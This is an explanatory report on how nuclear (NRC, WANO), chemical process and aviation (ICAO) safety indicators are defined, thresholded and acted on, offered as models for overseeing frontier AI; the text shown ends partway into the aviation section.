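# Safety indicators from nuclear power, aviation and process safety as models for frontier AI oversight

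## What safety indicators are for when disasters are rare

A safety indicator is a quantity that an organisation records regularly, by a fixed rule, to judge how safe an operation is. Nuclear power stations, airlines and chemical plants depend on them because their worst accidents are too rare to be used to measure safety. A refinery can run for thirty years without an explosion and then have one, so its managers can infer little from an accident-free record about whether the plant has become more dangerous. To detect a decline in safety while there is still time to act, managers and regulators count smaller events and check the condition of the equipment and procedures that keep a small event from becoming a large one.

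Four systems of this kind have run long enough to leave a record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, grades each plant under its Reactor Oversight Process, using data the plant reports and deficiencies inspectors find. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members are the companies that run reactors, collects a common set of indicators so that members can compare their plants. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires states and aviation companies to set their own safety indicators and targets. In oil refining and petrochemicals, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) sorts events into four tiers, from serious releases of material at the top to lapses in everyday discipline at the bottom.

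Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers are the companies that train them. Governments, outside evaluators and the developers' own safety staff oversee frontier AI by checking whether developers keep the models' dangers under control. The outcomes they most want to prevent, such as a model helping someone release a deadly pathogen, have no series of past cases from which to compute a rate. Reactors have decades of operating history, but frontier models have only a few years. Developers also replace these models within months, so a record without disasters may cover models that nobody uses any more.

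### The wrong count at Texas City

Before BP's refinery at Texas City exploded in March 2005, its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average. The rate had improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate left out deaths. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins compares these figures with BP's count of incidents in which material escaped from the equipment meant to hold it. That count rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but by Hopkins's account it did not matter to the company.

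Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicles and crushed hands. Safety specialists class these under personal safety. They distinguish it from process safety, which concerns escapes of toxic or flammable material that can kill many people at once. The two kinds of accident have different causes, so a site can be good at preventing one kind but not the other. Hopkins pointed out that nobody in aviation would judge how safely an airline flies by its staff injury rate.

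Counting deaths does not solve the problem either, at least for a single site. Hopkins described a "zoom effect": a regulator can compute a meaningful fatality rate for a whole industry, but a single plant may go years without a death, and one death is then almost no evidence of a trend. The plant's managers have to count something that happens more often.

### The basic terms, applied to one tank

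A storage tank illustrates each of the basic terms. The example comes from *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), an article in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). A road tanker delivers flammable liquid to the tank. A level controller regulates the filling, and a separate switch cuts off the flow if the liquid still rises dangerously high. Any spilled liquid collects in a walled area around the tank, where a spark could ignite it.

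A lagging indicator is a count or rate of harm or loss that has already happened. If the disaster to prevent is an explosion, explosions per year is a lagging indicator and, on a wider definition, so is spills per year. A leading indicator measures conditions or activities that people think will change before harm does, such as the share of cut-off switch inspections that are overdue.

Some events go part of the way from the overdue inspection to the explosion. Suppose the controller fails, the liquid rises and the high-level alarm sounds. Engineers call this a demand on the alarm. Nothing has spilled, but the event is a precursor because it followed part of a known path to an accident. A leak that does not ignite is also a precursor, further along the same path. Travers (2016), in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator*, would start counting even earlier. He argues that a filling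 has gone wrong as soon as the liquid passes its planned level, because the designers meant the tank to operate without ever setting off the alarm.

A bare count can mislead if the amount of activity changes. Four alarm demands in 200 fillings is a worse record than six in 1,000, but comparing them requires the denominator, the number of fillings. BP's 399 and 607 are bare counts, so reading them as a decline in safety assumes that the refinery's activity did not also rise by about half by 2004. That assumption is probably safe, but a rate would have made it unnecessary.

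The choice of denominator is disputed. In *Review of Existing Aviation Safety Metrics*, Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues note that Boeing divides accidents by departures because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours flown. They object that a good statistical fit is a poor reason for choosing a measure. The objection seems only half right, since accidents may correlate with departures because the danger lies in take-off and landing.

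Finally, an indicator needs a threshold, a value that triggers a specified response. A manager might decide that if there are more than five demands per 1,000 fillings, deliveries will stop until an engineer has checked the controller. Without such a rule, people can report a worsening number without acting on it, as happened with the count of releases at Texas City.

### The dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

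The tank example shows why people disagree about the words "leading" and "lagging". A small leak from a corroded valve is a lagging indicator of a missed inspection and a leading indicator of a possible explosion. Kaspers and colleagues credit this point to the safety specialist Erikson, who observed that the output of one process is the input to the next, so the labels make sense only relative to a particular process.

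Published schemes differ on whether the same event is a leading or a lagging indicator. Suppose the controller fails and the cut-off switch stops the flow just in time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which attaches indicators to each safety barrier, would classify this as lagging because it is a near miss caused by a failed controller. The American Petroleum Institute's tiered approach would classify it as leading because the activation of the switch is a challenge to a safety system. AIChE presents both classifications.

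HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for companies with major hazards, is based on the idea that an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. HSE assumes that all controls deteriorate, so it advises companies to choose a leading and a lagging indicator for each one to help managers find the holes before they line up. However, Hopkins found three kinds of measure in the guide, which HSE sorted in three incompatible ways.

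| Measure on the tank | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's distinction of inputs from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of switch tests done on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of switches that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Switches that fail during a real filling | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins found the same problem in the report of the panel, chaired by James Baker, that reviewed BP's refineries after the explosion. The panel blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators, yet one of its most prominent recommendations was a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, which is also a lagging indicator. In Hopkins's reading, BP's injury rate failed because it measured personal safety, not because it was lagging.

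Hopkins therefore argued that managers of a hazardous plant should measure how well its controls are working. He considered control failures in real use the best evidence, because each one brings the plant a step closer to an accident. If these failures are frequent enough to give a rate, managers should count them and try to reduce the rate. If they are too rare, managers should count failures in testing instead, and if those are also too rare, they should track whether tests are done on time. Measures of activity come last because a company can test every switch on schedule and still find that many of them do not work. Hopkins thought it mattered little whether the resulting measure was called leading or lagging.

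He did not mean that managers may ignore warnings that they cannot count. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, the plant had an episode of abnormally low temperature that should have alarmed its operators. A precursor like that calls for investigation, but it is too unusual to count and track as an indicator.

The journal *Safety Science* printed a set of replies to Hopkins in 2009, which *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) sorts into two camps. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson wanted to keep the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, though they disagreed about what it meant. Woods, Wreathall and Zwetsloot thought the field should turn to more pressing matters, such as whether indicators help an organisation to learn. Hopkins answered that his critics were using two conceptions of the distinction, a relative one in which an indicator leads or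 lags the failure of a particular barrier, and an absolute one in which it leads or lags a single event, usually the escape of material. He thought they applied neither consistently.

Mazri goes further and argues that the classification itself is defective. The terms came from economics, where a leading indicator turns before the economy does and everyone can see the turn in the data. Safety has no agreed turning point. Depending on the theory of accidents, it might be a release, a weakened barrier or a change in how the organisation works, so no single dividing line between "before" and "after" fits them all. He accepts that decision makers have good reason to want advance notice.

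That concession is the weakest point in Hopkins's position. To call a measure "leading" is to claim that it changes before harm occurs. That claim can be false, and dropping the word does not settle whether it is true. Hopkins wrote that improving his preferred measures "must enhance process safety", which is plausible for leaks and failed alarms, but he offered no test of it.

Some evidence suggests that supposedly lagging measures can give advance warning. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017 and compared each year's incidents with fatal accidents the next year. After adjustment for hours worked, each additional near miss was associated with about 3 per cent higher odds of a fatal accident the following year, and each injury that cost working days with about 2 per cent higher odds. Permanently disabling injuries, the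 most serious kind short of death, showed no clear relation, but there were only 1,010 of them and the estimate was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. These results seem to support Hopkins's preference for frequent events.

The mining result is weaker evidence for early warning than it first appears. Yorio and colleagues adjusted only for hours, so a mine with a bad roof would have both more near misses and more deaths year after year. Their figures may mostly reflect lasting differences in danger between mines. That is useful to a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, but it does not show that a rise in near misses at one mine warns of a death there. They also found 67 per cent more reported near misses in the year after a fatal accident. Conditions may have worsened, or workers shaken by the accident may have begun to report near misses they would previously have left unreported.

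There is still no agreement on whether a near miss is a leading or a lagging indicator. Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators*, describe a slip at a worksite as lagging if it is treated as a result of poor housekeeping and leading if it is treated as a warning of a worse accident. Travers, who worked on HSE's guide, argues that a near miss is always a lagging indicator, because it is the unwanted outcome of a control that has already failed. His concern is practical, since people who call an event a near miss tend to dismiss it as luck. But he too holds that the information matters more than the label.

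### Reliability, concurrent validity and predictive validity

An indicator can go wrong in three separate ways, whatever its label, and evidence that it is sound in one respect is not evidence about the others.

An indicator is reliable if two people who apply the rule to the same events arrive at the same number. This is hard to achieve. The Baker panel wanted BP to count fires, and to make the count repeatable it had to specify that soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch both count, but a fire in an office rubbish bin does not. In aviation, Kaspers and colleagues found that the official distinction between an incident and a serious incident is vague enough for organisations and states to draw it differently. Some people in the industry also disagree about what an indicator is. ICAO defines a safety performance indicator as a data-based parameter, but *Safety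 Performance Indicators* (Jackman, 2018) reports research by the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, in which some respondents used the term for any general area of concern.

Concurrent validity is agreement between an indicator and another judgement of safety made at the same time. For the tank, an analyst could compare the share of overdue inspections with a visiting inspector's grade for the site in the same quarter. Agreement is reassuring only if the inspector reached the grade independently. If she looked at the list of overdue inspections first, the two would agree even if neither was closely related to the risk of an explosion.

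An indicator has predictive validity if it forecasts later accidents or precursors. Here the analyst would check whether quarters with many overdue inspections come before quarters with many alarm demands. Explosions are too rare to test against, even across a hundred tanks, so researchers commonly use precursors instead, but the link from precursors to disasters remains an assumption. Mazri notes that nobody has shown that the steady ratio of small events to large ones, familiar from studies of workplace injuries, holds for process accidents.

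An indicator can also be valid for one kind of accident but not another. Texas City's injury rate might have predicted the next year's falls and crushed hands quite well, but it would still have been worthless for predicting explosions.

Predictive validity is the one of the three that operators and regulators most need, and it has the least evidence behind it. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and found little published empirical research and no demonstration of the expected logical connection between leading and lagging indicators. Kaspers and colleagues, who compiled more than 600 proposed metrics before removing duplicates, reached much the same view of aviation. They write that without data, the case for measures of safety activity depends on credible reasoning about how accidents happen, and therefore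 on which model of accidents the reasoner has adopted.

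## How nuclear plants are measured: the NRC's colours and the WANO index

The NRC bases its indicators on an explicit model of how a reactor accident happens. First, something disrupts the plant, such as a loss of grid power. Then the systems that should shut down and cool the reactor fail, followed by the barriers around the fuel. Radioactive material escapes, and only the emergency plan is left to protect people nearby. The NRC measures performance at each of these steps. For some indicators, it also uses mathematical models of the sequence to decide how bad a number must be before it intervenes.

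This approach, the Reactor Oversight Process, began at all operating American reactors on 2 April 2000. It replaced a system that depended much more on managers' judgement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, NRC staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. From the late 1980s senior managers also met to decide which plants to put on a Watch List. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) acknowledges that many people found these decisions subjective and unpredictable, that the agency's regions treated plants differently, and that a regional administrator could veto the outcome. A plant on the list usually shut down for a year or two, which cost perhaps $250 million to $500 million.

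An inspection finding is a deficiency that an inspector records and the NRC grades by its effect on risk. In 1998 the NRC's staff proposed to score every finding and add up the scores. The commissioners who head the agency disliked the scoring and objected to labelling performance categories with colours. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed a set of objective indicators with thresholds. Plants with good numbers would manage their own problems, and the regulator would become more involved as the numbers worsened. The final design combined NEI's thresholds with the NRC's inspections and kept the colours. Two sites in each of the NRC's four regions tried it for six months in 1999.

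### Seven cornerstones and seventeen indicators

The NRC divides safe operation into seven areas called cornerstones. Four of them follow the accident sequence: initiating events, mitigating systems, barrier integrity and emergency preparedness. An initiating event disrupts the plant and may trigger its safety systems. Mitigating systems are the pumps, generators and valves that respond. The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed reactor coolant circuit and the containment building. Two more cornerstones cover radiation doses to the public and to workers in normal operation, and the seventh covers security.

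The table below lists the indicators in effect from January 2025 and the values at which each leaves the green band. The values come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, and "critical hours" are hours when the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Over 3 | Over 6 | Over 25 |
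| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | Over 6 | None | None |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications, in four quarters | Over 1 | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures, in four quarters | Over 5 or 6, by reactor type | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating System Performance Index, one for each of five systems | Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 |
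| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity of the coolant, as a share of the legal limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Barrier integrity | Coolant leakage, as a share of the legal limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Success rate in drills, exercises and real events, over eight quarters | Under 90% | Under 70% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Share of key emergency staff who took part, over eight quarters | Under 80% | Under 60% | None |
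| Emergency preparedness | Prolonged loss of emergency facilities or equipment, in one quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | None |
| Worker radiation safety | Lapses in controlling access and exposure, in four quarters | Over 2 | Over 5 | None |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose values, in four quarters | Over 1 | Over 3 | None |
| Security | Performance of security equipment | Not public | Not public | Not public |

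An unplanned power change is a change of more than 20 per cent of full power that operators begin within 72 hours of discovering something abnormal. A safety system functional failure is an event or condition that by itself prevented, or could have prevented, a vital function such as shutting down the reactor or removing its heat. A scram has complications if it meets one of six conditions that make recovery harder, for instance if the normal supply of water to the steam system is unavailable. In Hopkins's terms for chemical plants, most of these are failures of controls in real use.

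The NRC also considered and rejected several indicators. It rejected the amount of emergency training conducted because people can complete training without being able to perform. It rejected the share of corrective actions finished on time because each plant defined "on time" differently. It rejected leakage from the containment building because some plants recorded the leakage they found, while others recorded only what remained after repairs. These are problems of reliability in the sense of the previous section, and they show how much the NRC's choice depended on what plants already measured in the same way.

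Plants calculate their own figures and send them to the NRC about 21 days after each quarter ends. The agency then posts the figures and their colours on its website, according to its *ROP Framework*. Reporting is formally voluntary, but federal rules require whatever a plant submits to be complete and accurate. Under the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification*, inspectors check samples of the data against other records. They compare the number of scrams with the event reports that plants must file separately, and they check drill attendance sheets to see whether the people the plant counted were there.

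The indicators leave out much of what people usually mean by safety culture. The NRC created no indicator for any of the three "cross-cutting" areas that can affect every cornerstone: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. The designers assumed that a plant with a poor culture would eventually cross some other threshold or attract inspection findings. Inspectors do tag findings by area, and the NRC raises the pattern with a plant that has 20 findings in 12 months under human performance, or 12 under finding and fixing problems. When the agency reviewed an earlier version of this tagging in 2014, it concluded that the patterns had not been a precursor to declining performance.

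### The scram rate worked through

The scram indicator is the easiest to calculate by hand. The plant counts all its unplanned scrams in the last four quarters, whether the protection system or an operator triggered them, and applies this formula:

rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80 per cent of capacity. A full year has 8,760 hours, so a reactor that stops only for refuelling and minor repairs might run for about 8,000.

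| Unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours | Rate | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | Green |
| 4 | 3.5 | White |
| 7 | 6.1 | Yellow |
| 29 | 25.4 | Red |

One more scram can move a plant from green to white, but it would need to scram about every twelve days to reach red. The colour also depends on how long the reactor ran. A reactor that ran for only 4,000 hours because of a long repair would turn white after two scrams, since 2 × 7,000 ÷ 4,000 is also 3.5.

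Some people in the industry objected to counting scrams that operators trigger by hand, because they feared that an operator facing a worsening fault might hesitate to shut down the reactor to protect the plant's figures. In response, the NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months. It found that the replacement would probably miss some scrams that the original caught, and that fixing this would make the rules more complicated, so it kept the original.

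### Where the thresholds come from

A plant moves from green to white when its result on an indicator is unusual compared with other plants. NEI gave the NRC charts showing the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator. For each indicator, NRC staff picked a round number that would have left about 95 per cent of plants in green. They preferred this to a formula based on the average and the spread, because a few very bad plants would have raised both and loosened the threshold for everyone.

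This is a relative standard. A plant is green on scrams if it does as well as nearly all American plants did in the 1990s, and the scram thresholds have not changed since. They now separate few plants from the rest. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of its 95 reactors in the top performance category (*NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, Nuclear Engineering International).

For unplanned power changes and safety system functional failures, the staff added one standard deviation to the industry average from mid-1995 to mid-1997 instead of using the 95 per cent method, then adjusted some of the results after seeing newer data. If plants' figures followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of them would lie above a threshold set this way, so white was originally less unusual on these indicators than on those set by the 95 per cent method.

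The other two thresholds are based instead on core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage. Analysts calculate it from a model that lists the events that could start an accident and follows each one through the possible failures of the systems that should stop it. Each sequence contributes the frequency of its starting event multiplied by the probability that the failures that follow all occur.

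An invented example shows how a model of this kind can be used to set a threshold. Suppose that after any scram there is a 2 in 1,000,000 chance that the cooling systems all fail and the fuel melts. Five extra scrams a year would raise the core damage frequency by 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000, a year. The NRC draws the line between white and yellow at that rise, so the threshold in this example would be five scrams a year above the normal rate. The line between yellow and red is a rise ten times as large, 1 in 10,000 a year.

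To set the real values, analysts varied the input for each indicator in models of actual plants until the core damage frequency had risen by the chosen amount. They used seven simplified models that the NRC had developed and six that belonged to plant owners, and NEI supplied results from twelve more. For some indicators, the calculated frequency hardly changed even when the analysts changed the input a great deal, so the staff had to find another basis for those values.

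The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from the NRC's existing guidance on changes to a reactor's licence. Under that guidance, the agency may accept a permanent change only if it raises the core damage frequency by no more than that amount. Applying the figure to indicators assumes that an uncorrected decline in performance is equivalent to a permanent change in the plant. This seems reasonable for a year of frequent scrams, but less so for a single lapse, which may never happen again.

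This method is useful because it gives the colours a common meaning. Scrams and faulty generators aren't measured in the same units, but the NRC can convert both into a change in the probability of core damage. The conversion depends on the accuracy of the model, and the scram thresholds are the same for every plant even though a scram is more dangerous in some designs than in others. A red indicator corresponds to one additional case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation at that plant, so it does not mean that an accident is near. The NRC describes red as a level at which some margin remains.

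### Why many indicators have no red band

Only the scram rate and the five system indexes can turn red. The NRC had no model linking a particular value of the other indicators to a rise of 1 in 10,000, and its reasons for not setting a red threshold for them vary.

Unplanned power changes, functional failures and scrams with complications can be rated no worse than white because the NRC staff could not tie them directly to risk data. The NRC still regards power changes and functional failures as leading indicators of scrams and of trouble in the safety systems, and it found that both had agreed well with its own earlier judgements of plants.

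The two barrier indicators turn white at half the legal limit for leakage or radioactivity and yellow at the limit itself. The NRC considers a red band unnecessary because a plant that exceeds the limit must shut down within a short time. Plants normally operate far below even half the limit, so these indicators may stay green while something is wrong. They stayed green at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found severe corrosion in the reactor's lid in 2002.

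For emergency preparedness and radiation safety, the NRC found no risk basis for setting a score that would force a plant to close. It expects increased attention, and a legal order if necessary, to stop a decline before closure is needed.

### The emergency-drill threshold

The drill indicator shows how the NRC set a threshold without a risk model or good data. During an emergency, plant staff must classify how serious it is, notify authorities outside the plant, and recommend protective actions such as evacuation. The indicator is the share of these required tasks that staff performed correctly and on time over the last eight quarters.

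The NRC had no direct record of successes, so its staff estimated them from inspection reports on exercises between 1994 and 1997. They assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities and that the plant had succeeded wherever the inspector reported no problem. Those assumptions gave 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 per cent.

To measure normal variation, they then took the square root of the average success rate and got 9.7 percentage points, which they treated as a standard deviation. One standard deviation below the average was about 87 per cent, which they rounded up to 90 for the white threshold. Three standard deviations below was about 67 per cent, which they rounded up to 70 for the yellow threshold. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation".

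It is not a standard deviation, because the square root of a percentage depends on the choice of units. The square root of 96 is about 9.8, but the square root of 0.96 is 0.98, or 98 percentage points. The usual formula for the standard deviation of a success rate *p* over *n* independent opportunities is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The NRC expected a plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the two years that the indicator covers. With a 96.4 per cent success rate, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the white threshold lies almost four standard deviations below the average rather than one.

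Real drill results would vary somewhat more than this, because one bad drill can produce several failures. Even so, a plant could be clearly worse than its peers and remain green. The 90 per cent standard is still defensible, though less because of this calculation than because a panel of experts from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed that it was demanding but workable.

The NRC also tracks how many key emergency staff take part in drills, because a plant could otherwise rehearse one small team many times, assess only the final performance and report an excellent success rate. The NRC had no historical data on participation and agreed a threshold of 80 per cent with the industry, although some of its own inspectors thought this too lenient to be meaningful. A plant that is green on both indicators has had at least 80 per cent of its key emergency staff take part within two years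 and has got at least 90 per cent of the critical tasks right.

A plant whose success rate is falling can schedule extra drills to raise it. NRC staff considered limiting how many drills could count, but decided against it because they wanted plants to practise more.

### The Mitigating System Performance Index

The NRC originally measured safety systems by the share of time they were out of service. An emergency generator, for example, left the green band once it was unavailable for more than 2.5 per cent of the time. This treated every plant alike, but losing one generator matters much more at a plant with two than at one with four. It also separated availability from reliability, even though a generator can count as available all year and still fail to start.

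In April 2006 the NRC and the industry replaced this measure with the Mitigating System Performance Index, which estimates how much a system's recent record has changed the plant's core damage frequency. Each plant calculates it separately for five systems: emergency power, high-pressure injection of coolant, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. The index covers the last twelve quarters and has two parts:

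index = unavailability part + unreliability part

For the unavailability part, the plant subtracts a baseline from the share of time each "train" (one of the parallel sets of equipment that can do the same job) was out of service. It multiplies the difference by a weight from its own risk model. The weight reflects how much the core damage frequency would rise if that train were never available. For the unreliability part, the plant makes a similar calculation for individual components, with separate weights for failing to start, failing to take up the load and failing to keep running. It then adds up the results for all the trains and components.

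Suppose that a generator has a weight of 1 in 10,000 a year and a baseline of 1 per cent, and that it was actually out of service for 2.5 per cent of the time. The excess of 1.5 per cent multiplied by 1 in 10,000 is 1.5 in 1,000,000. That is above the first threshold, so the indicator is white. At a plant with more spare generators the weight might be only a fifth as large. The same record would then give 0.3 in 1,000,000, which is green. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the NRC's method.)

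A plant that takes a train out of service for less planned maintenance than its baseline allows must still enter the baseline figure, so it earns no credit for skipping maintenance. For unplanned outages, however, a better record than the industry average can make that part of the sum negative. A plant that exceeds a separate limit on failures is rated white even if the calculated change in risk is small.

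This precision makes the index complex. Inspectors must check the hours out of service, the classification of each failure, the estimated number of times each component had to start, and any weight that has changed by more than 25 per cent since the last revision. A member of the public can recalculate the scram rate from two numbers but is unlikely to be able to recalculate the index. The NRC also does not apply the index to newer designs such as the AP1000, whose safety systems are passive, and operators of those plants report no substitute from this group of indicators.

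### Inspection findings and the Action Matrix

The NRC designed the indicators to cover only part of a plant. Its inspectors examine whatever the indicators do not measure well, and it grades their findings with the same four colours. One founding principle was that crossing a threshold should mean the same thing whether the evidence came from an indicator or an inspector.

The NRC again uses core damage frequency to grade equipment problems. Suppose inspectors find that a maintenance error left an emergency pump unable to start for 60 days. If a full year without the pump would raise the plant's core damage frequency by 1.2 in 10,000, then 60 days, about a sixth of a year, account for roughly 2 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. The NRC first screens findings quickly, and its risk specialists examine only those that might be worse than green.

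Indicators and findings then go into a table called the Action Matrix, which sets the range of responses in advance. The version below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything green, or white findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspection only |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other white inputs | The plant analyses the causes; inspectors review its analysis |
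| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | A deeper inspection, including an independent look at how far the problem extends; a meeting with the regional administrator |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several yellow inputs, or one red | A wide inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, written commitments to improve, and normally a meeting with the commissioners within six months |
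| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

There are five columns but only four colours because safety at a reactor has several layers. One red input may mean a serious failure in one layer while the others are sound, so the NRC did not want it to close a plant automatically. A plant is placed in Column 5 when the agency judges that the operator has lost control, for instance because serious violations keep recurring, and not on the basis of a score. Officials can also depart from the prescribed response in the lower columns, but the agency's executive director must approve each deviation and tell the commissioners.

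Several rules prevent a plant from leaving closer oversight too early. If a poor indicator recovers before inspectors have finished examining the cause, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour, which stays in force until the inspectors are satisfied. A plant in Column 4 must complete its written commitments before it can leave that column. The rules also protect plants, because the NRC counts a problem only once when it produces both a poor indicator and an inspection finding.

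The present criteria are more lenient than the earlier ones. Previously, an accumulation of white inputs could move a plant into Column 3. In January 2026 the commissioners ended this and decided that white findings that a plant identifies itself should no longer count, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum from the Commission's secretary (Safford, 2026). Other decisions around the same time, together with proposed changes to security inspections, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

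Under the changed criteria, indicators that stop at white can no longer move a plant past Column 2. A plant with seven unplanned power changes per 7,000 hours and a plant with thirty both belong there, even if they have several other white inputs. The NRC considers power changes and functional failures to be its leading indicators, yet on their own they can now trigger only the mildest response above routine inspection. They can lead to stronger action only if inspectors following up a white indicator uncover something that deserves a yellow finding.

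In its account of the indicators, the NRC says it expects a few events with significant risk to occur "with little or no advanced indication of declining performance".

### WANO and INPO: measurement among peers

Operators have their own system of measurement, run by WANO. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 damaged confidence in nuclear power in other countries, and it showed that operators in the Soviet bloc and elsewhere had no regular way of learning from one another. Companies from both sides founded WANO in response in 1989. It collects common indicators, sends teams of experienced staff from member plants to review other plants, and circulates reports of events.

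American operators had taken a similar step a decade earlier, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates and rates plants, and shares the results with the chief executives of the companies that own the plants. It uses largely the same indicators as WANO.

The main WANO indicators are these, with the number of points that each contributes in a widely used version of the index:

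| Indicator | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Unit capability factor | Share of its maximum output that the plant could supply, leaving aside causes outside management's control | 15 |
| Forced loss rate | Share of output lost to unplanned shutdowns and power reductions, outside planned outages | 15 |
| Unplanned scrams | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 10 |
| Safety system performance | Unavailability of high-pressure injection, auxiliary feedwater and emergency power | 30 (10 each) |
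| Fuel reliability | Radioactivity in the coolant that indicates leaking fuel | 10 |
| Chemistry performance | Impurities and corrosion products in the plant's water | 5 |
| Collective radiation exposure | Total dose to everyone who works at the plant | 10 |
| Industrial safety accident rate | Injuries and deaths at work, by hours worked | 5 |

A plant receives full points for an indicator if it meets a target, none if it is worse than a lower limit, and a proportion in between. The points add up to an index from 0 to 100. WANO also collects figures that do not count towards the index, such as output lost because of problems on the electricity grid.

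A single bad result affects the WANO index much less than it affects the Action Matrix. A plant whose emergency generators are so unreliable that they earn no points would still score 90 if everything else were excellent. Under the NRC's process, a red indicator for emergency power would be enough to put the same plant in Column 4. An average is useful for comparing plants and setting goals, but it can conceal a weakness that matters in an accident.

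Nearly a third of the points also depend on producing electricity reliably. This is defensible, since a plant that keeps breaking down is probably not well maintained, and each breakdown may challenge its safety systems. But a manager can also raise output by postponing a shutdown that safety requires. Workplace injuries account for another 5 points, although Texas City suggests that they have little to do with major accidents.

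The two systems long differed on manual scrams as well. WANO's traditional indicator counts only automatic scrams. This removes the reason for an operator to hesitate before a manual one, but it also lets a plant keep a fault out of the figures by shutting down by hand just before the protection system acts. WANO has since added an indicator that covers both kinds. Worldwide, the rate of automatic scrams fell from nearly two per 7,000 hours in 1990 to well under one by the mid-2000s.

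WANO has published worldwide results, but it shares the results of individual plants only with its members. Some owners release their own scores. The results are confidential to encourage candour, since people may describe their mistakes more openly to fellow operators than to a regulator or a newspaper. WANO cannot fine a member or close a reactor. The pressure to improve comes from other executives, who know that an accident at one company's plant would harm them all.

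The NRC, by contrast, publishes nearly all its indicators, states in advance what each colour will lead to, and can legally shut a plant down. Anyone can therefore compare its colours with later events. Nobody outside the industry can do this properly for the WANO index because the plant-level scores are not available, so the claim that peer pressure works depends heavily on the industry's own account.

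The two are not completely separate. American plants enter the data for the NRC's Mitigating System Performance Index through a system that INPO runs, and the NRC's inspectors check the figures against reports from that system.

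## How airlines and states are measured: ICAO safety performance indicators

ICAO tells its 193 member states to measure the safety of their aviation, and to make airlines, airports and similar companies measure their own, but each state and company decides what to count. There is no compulsory set of indicators like the NRC's, so two airlines can both comply without sharing any indicators.

ICAO's safety management rules are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. States must follow the annex's standards unless they notify ICAO that their own rules differ, and should try to follow its recommended practices. Each state runs a state safety programme, which consists of the laws, procedures and activities it uses to manage aviation safety. It also requires safety management systems from its "service providers", which include airlines, flight schools,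 maintenance companies, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic control and airports. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018, Doc 9859) gives detailed advice on indicators.

### What changes in November 2026

ICAO's Council adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19 in June 2025. The amendment took legal effect on 4 November 2025, but states do not have to apply it until 26 November 2026. Until then they work under Amendment 1, which has applied since November 2019. The table below, from ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), gives the main changes to measurement.

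| Subject | Amendment 1 | Amendment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the state's aviation as a whole | The state must establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" | The state must establish indicators, with qualitative evidence as needed and targets where appropriate |
| Indicators that service providers choose | The state should ensure that it finds them acceptable | The state should ensure that providers take its own measurement into account |
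| Safety of each provider | The state should review it periodically | The state must monitor it |
| Categories for classifying reports | The state should use standard ones | The state must use categories aligned with standard ones |

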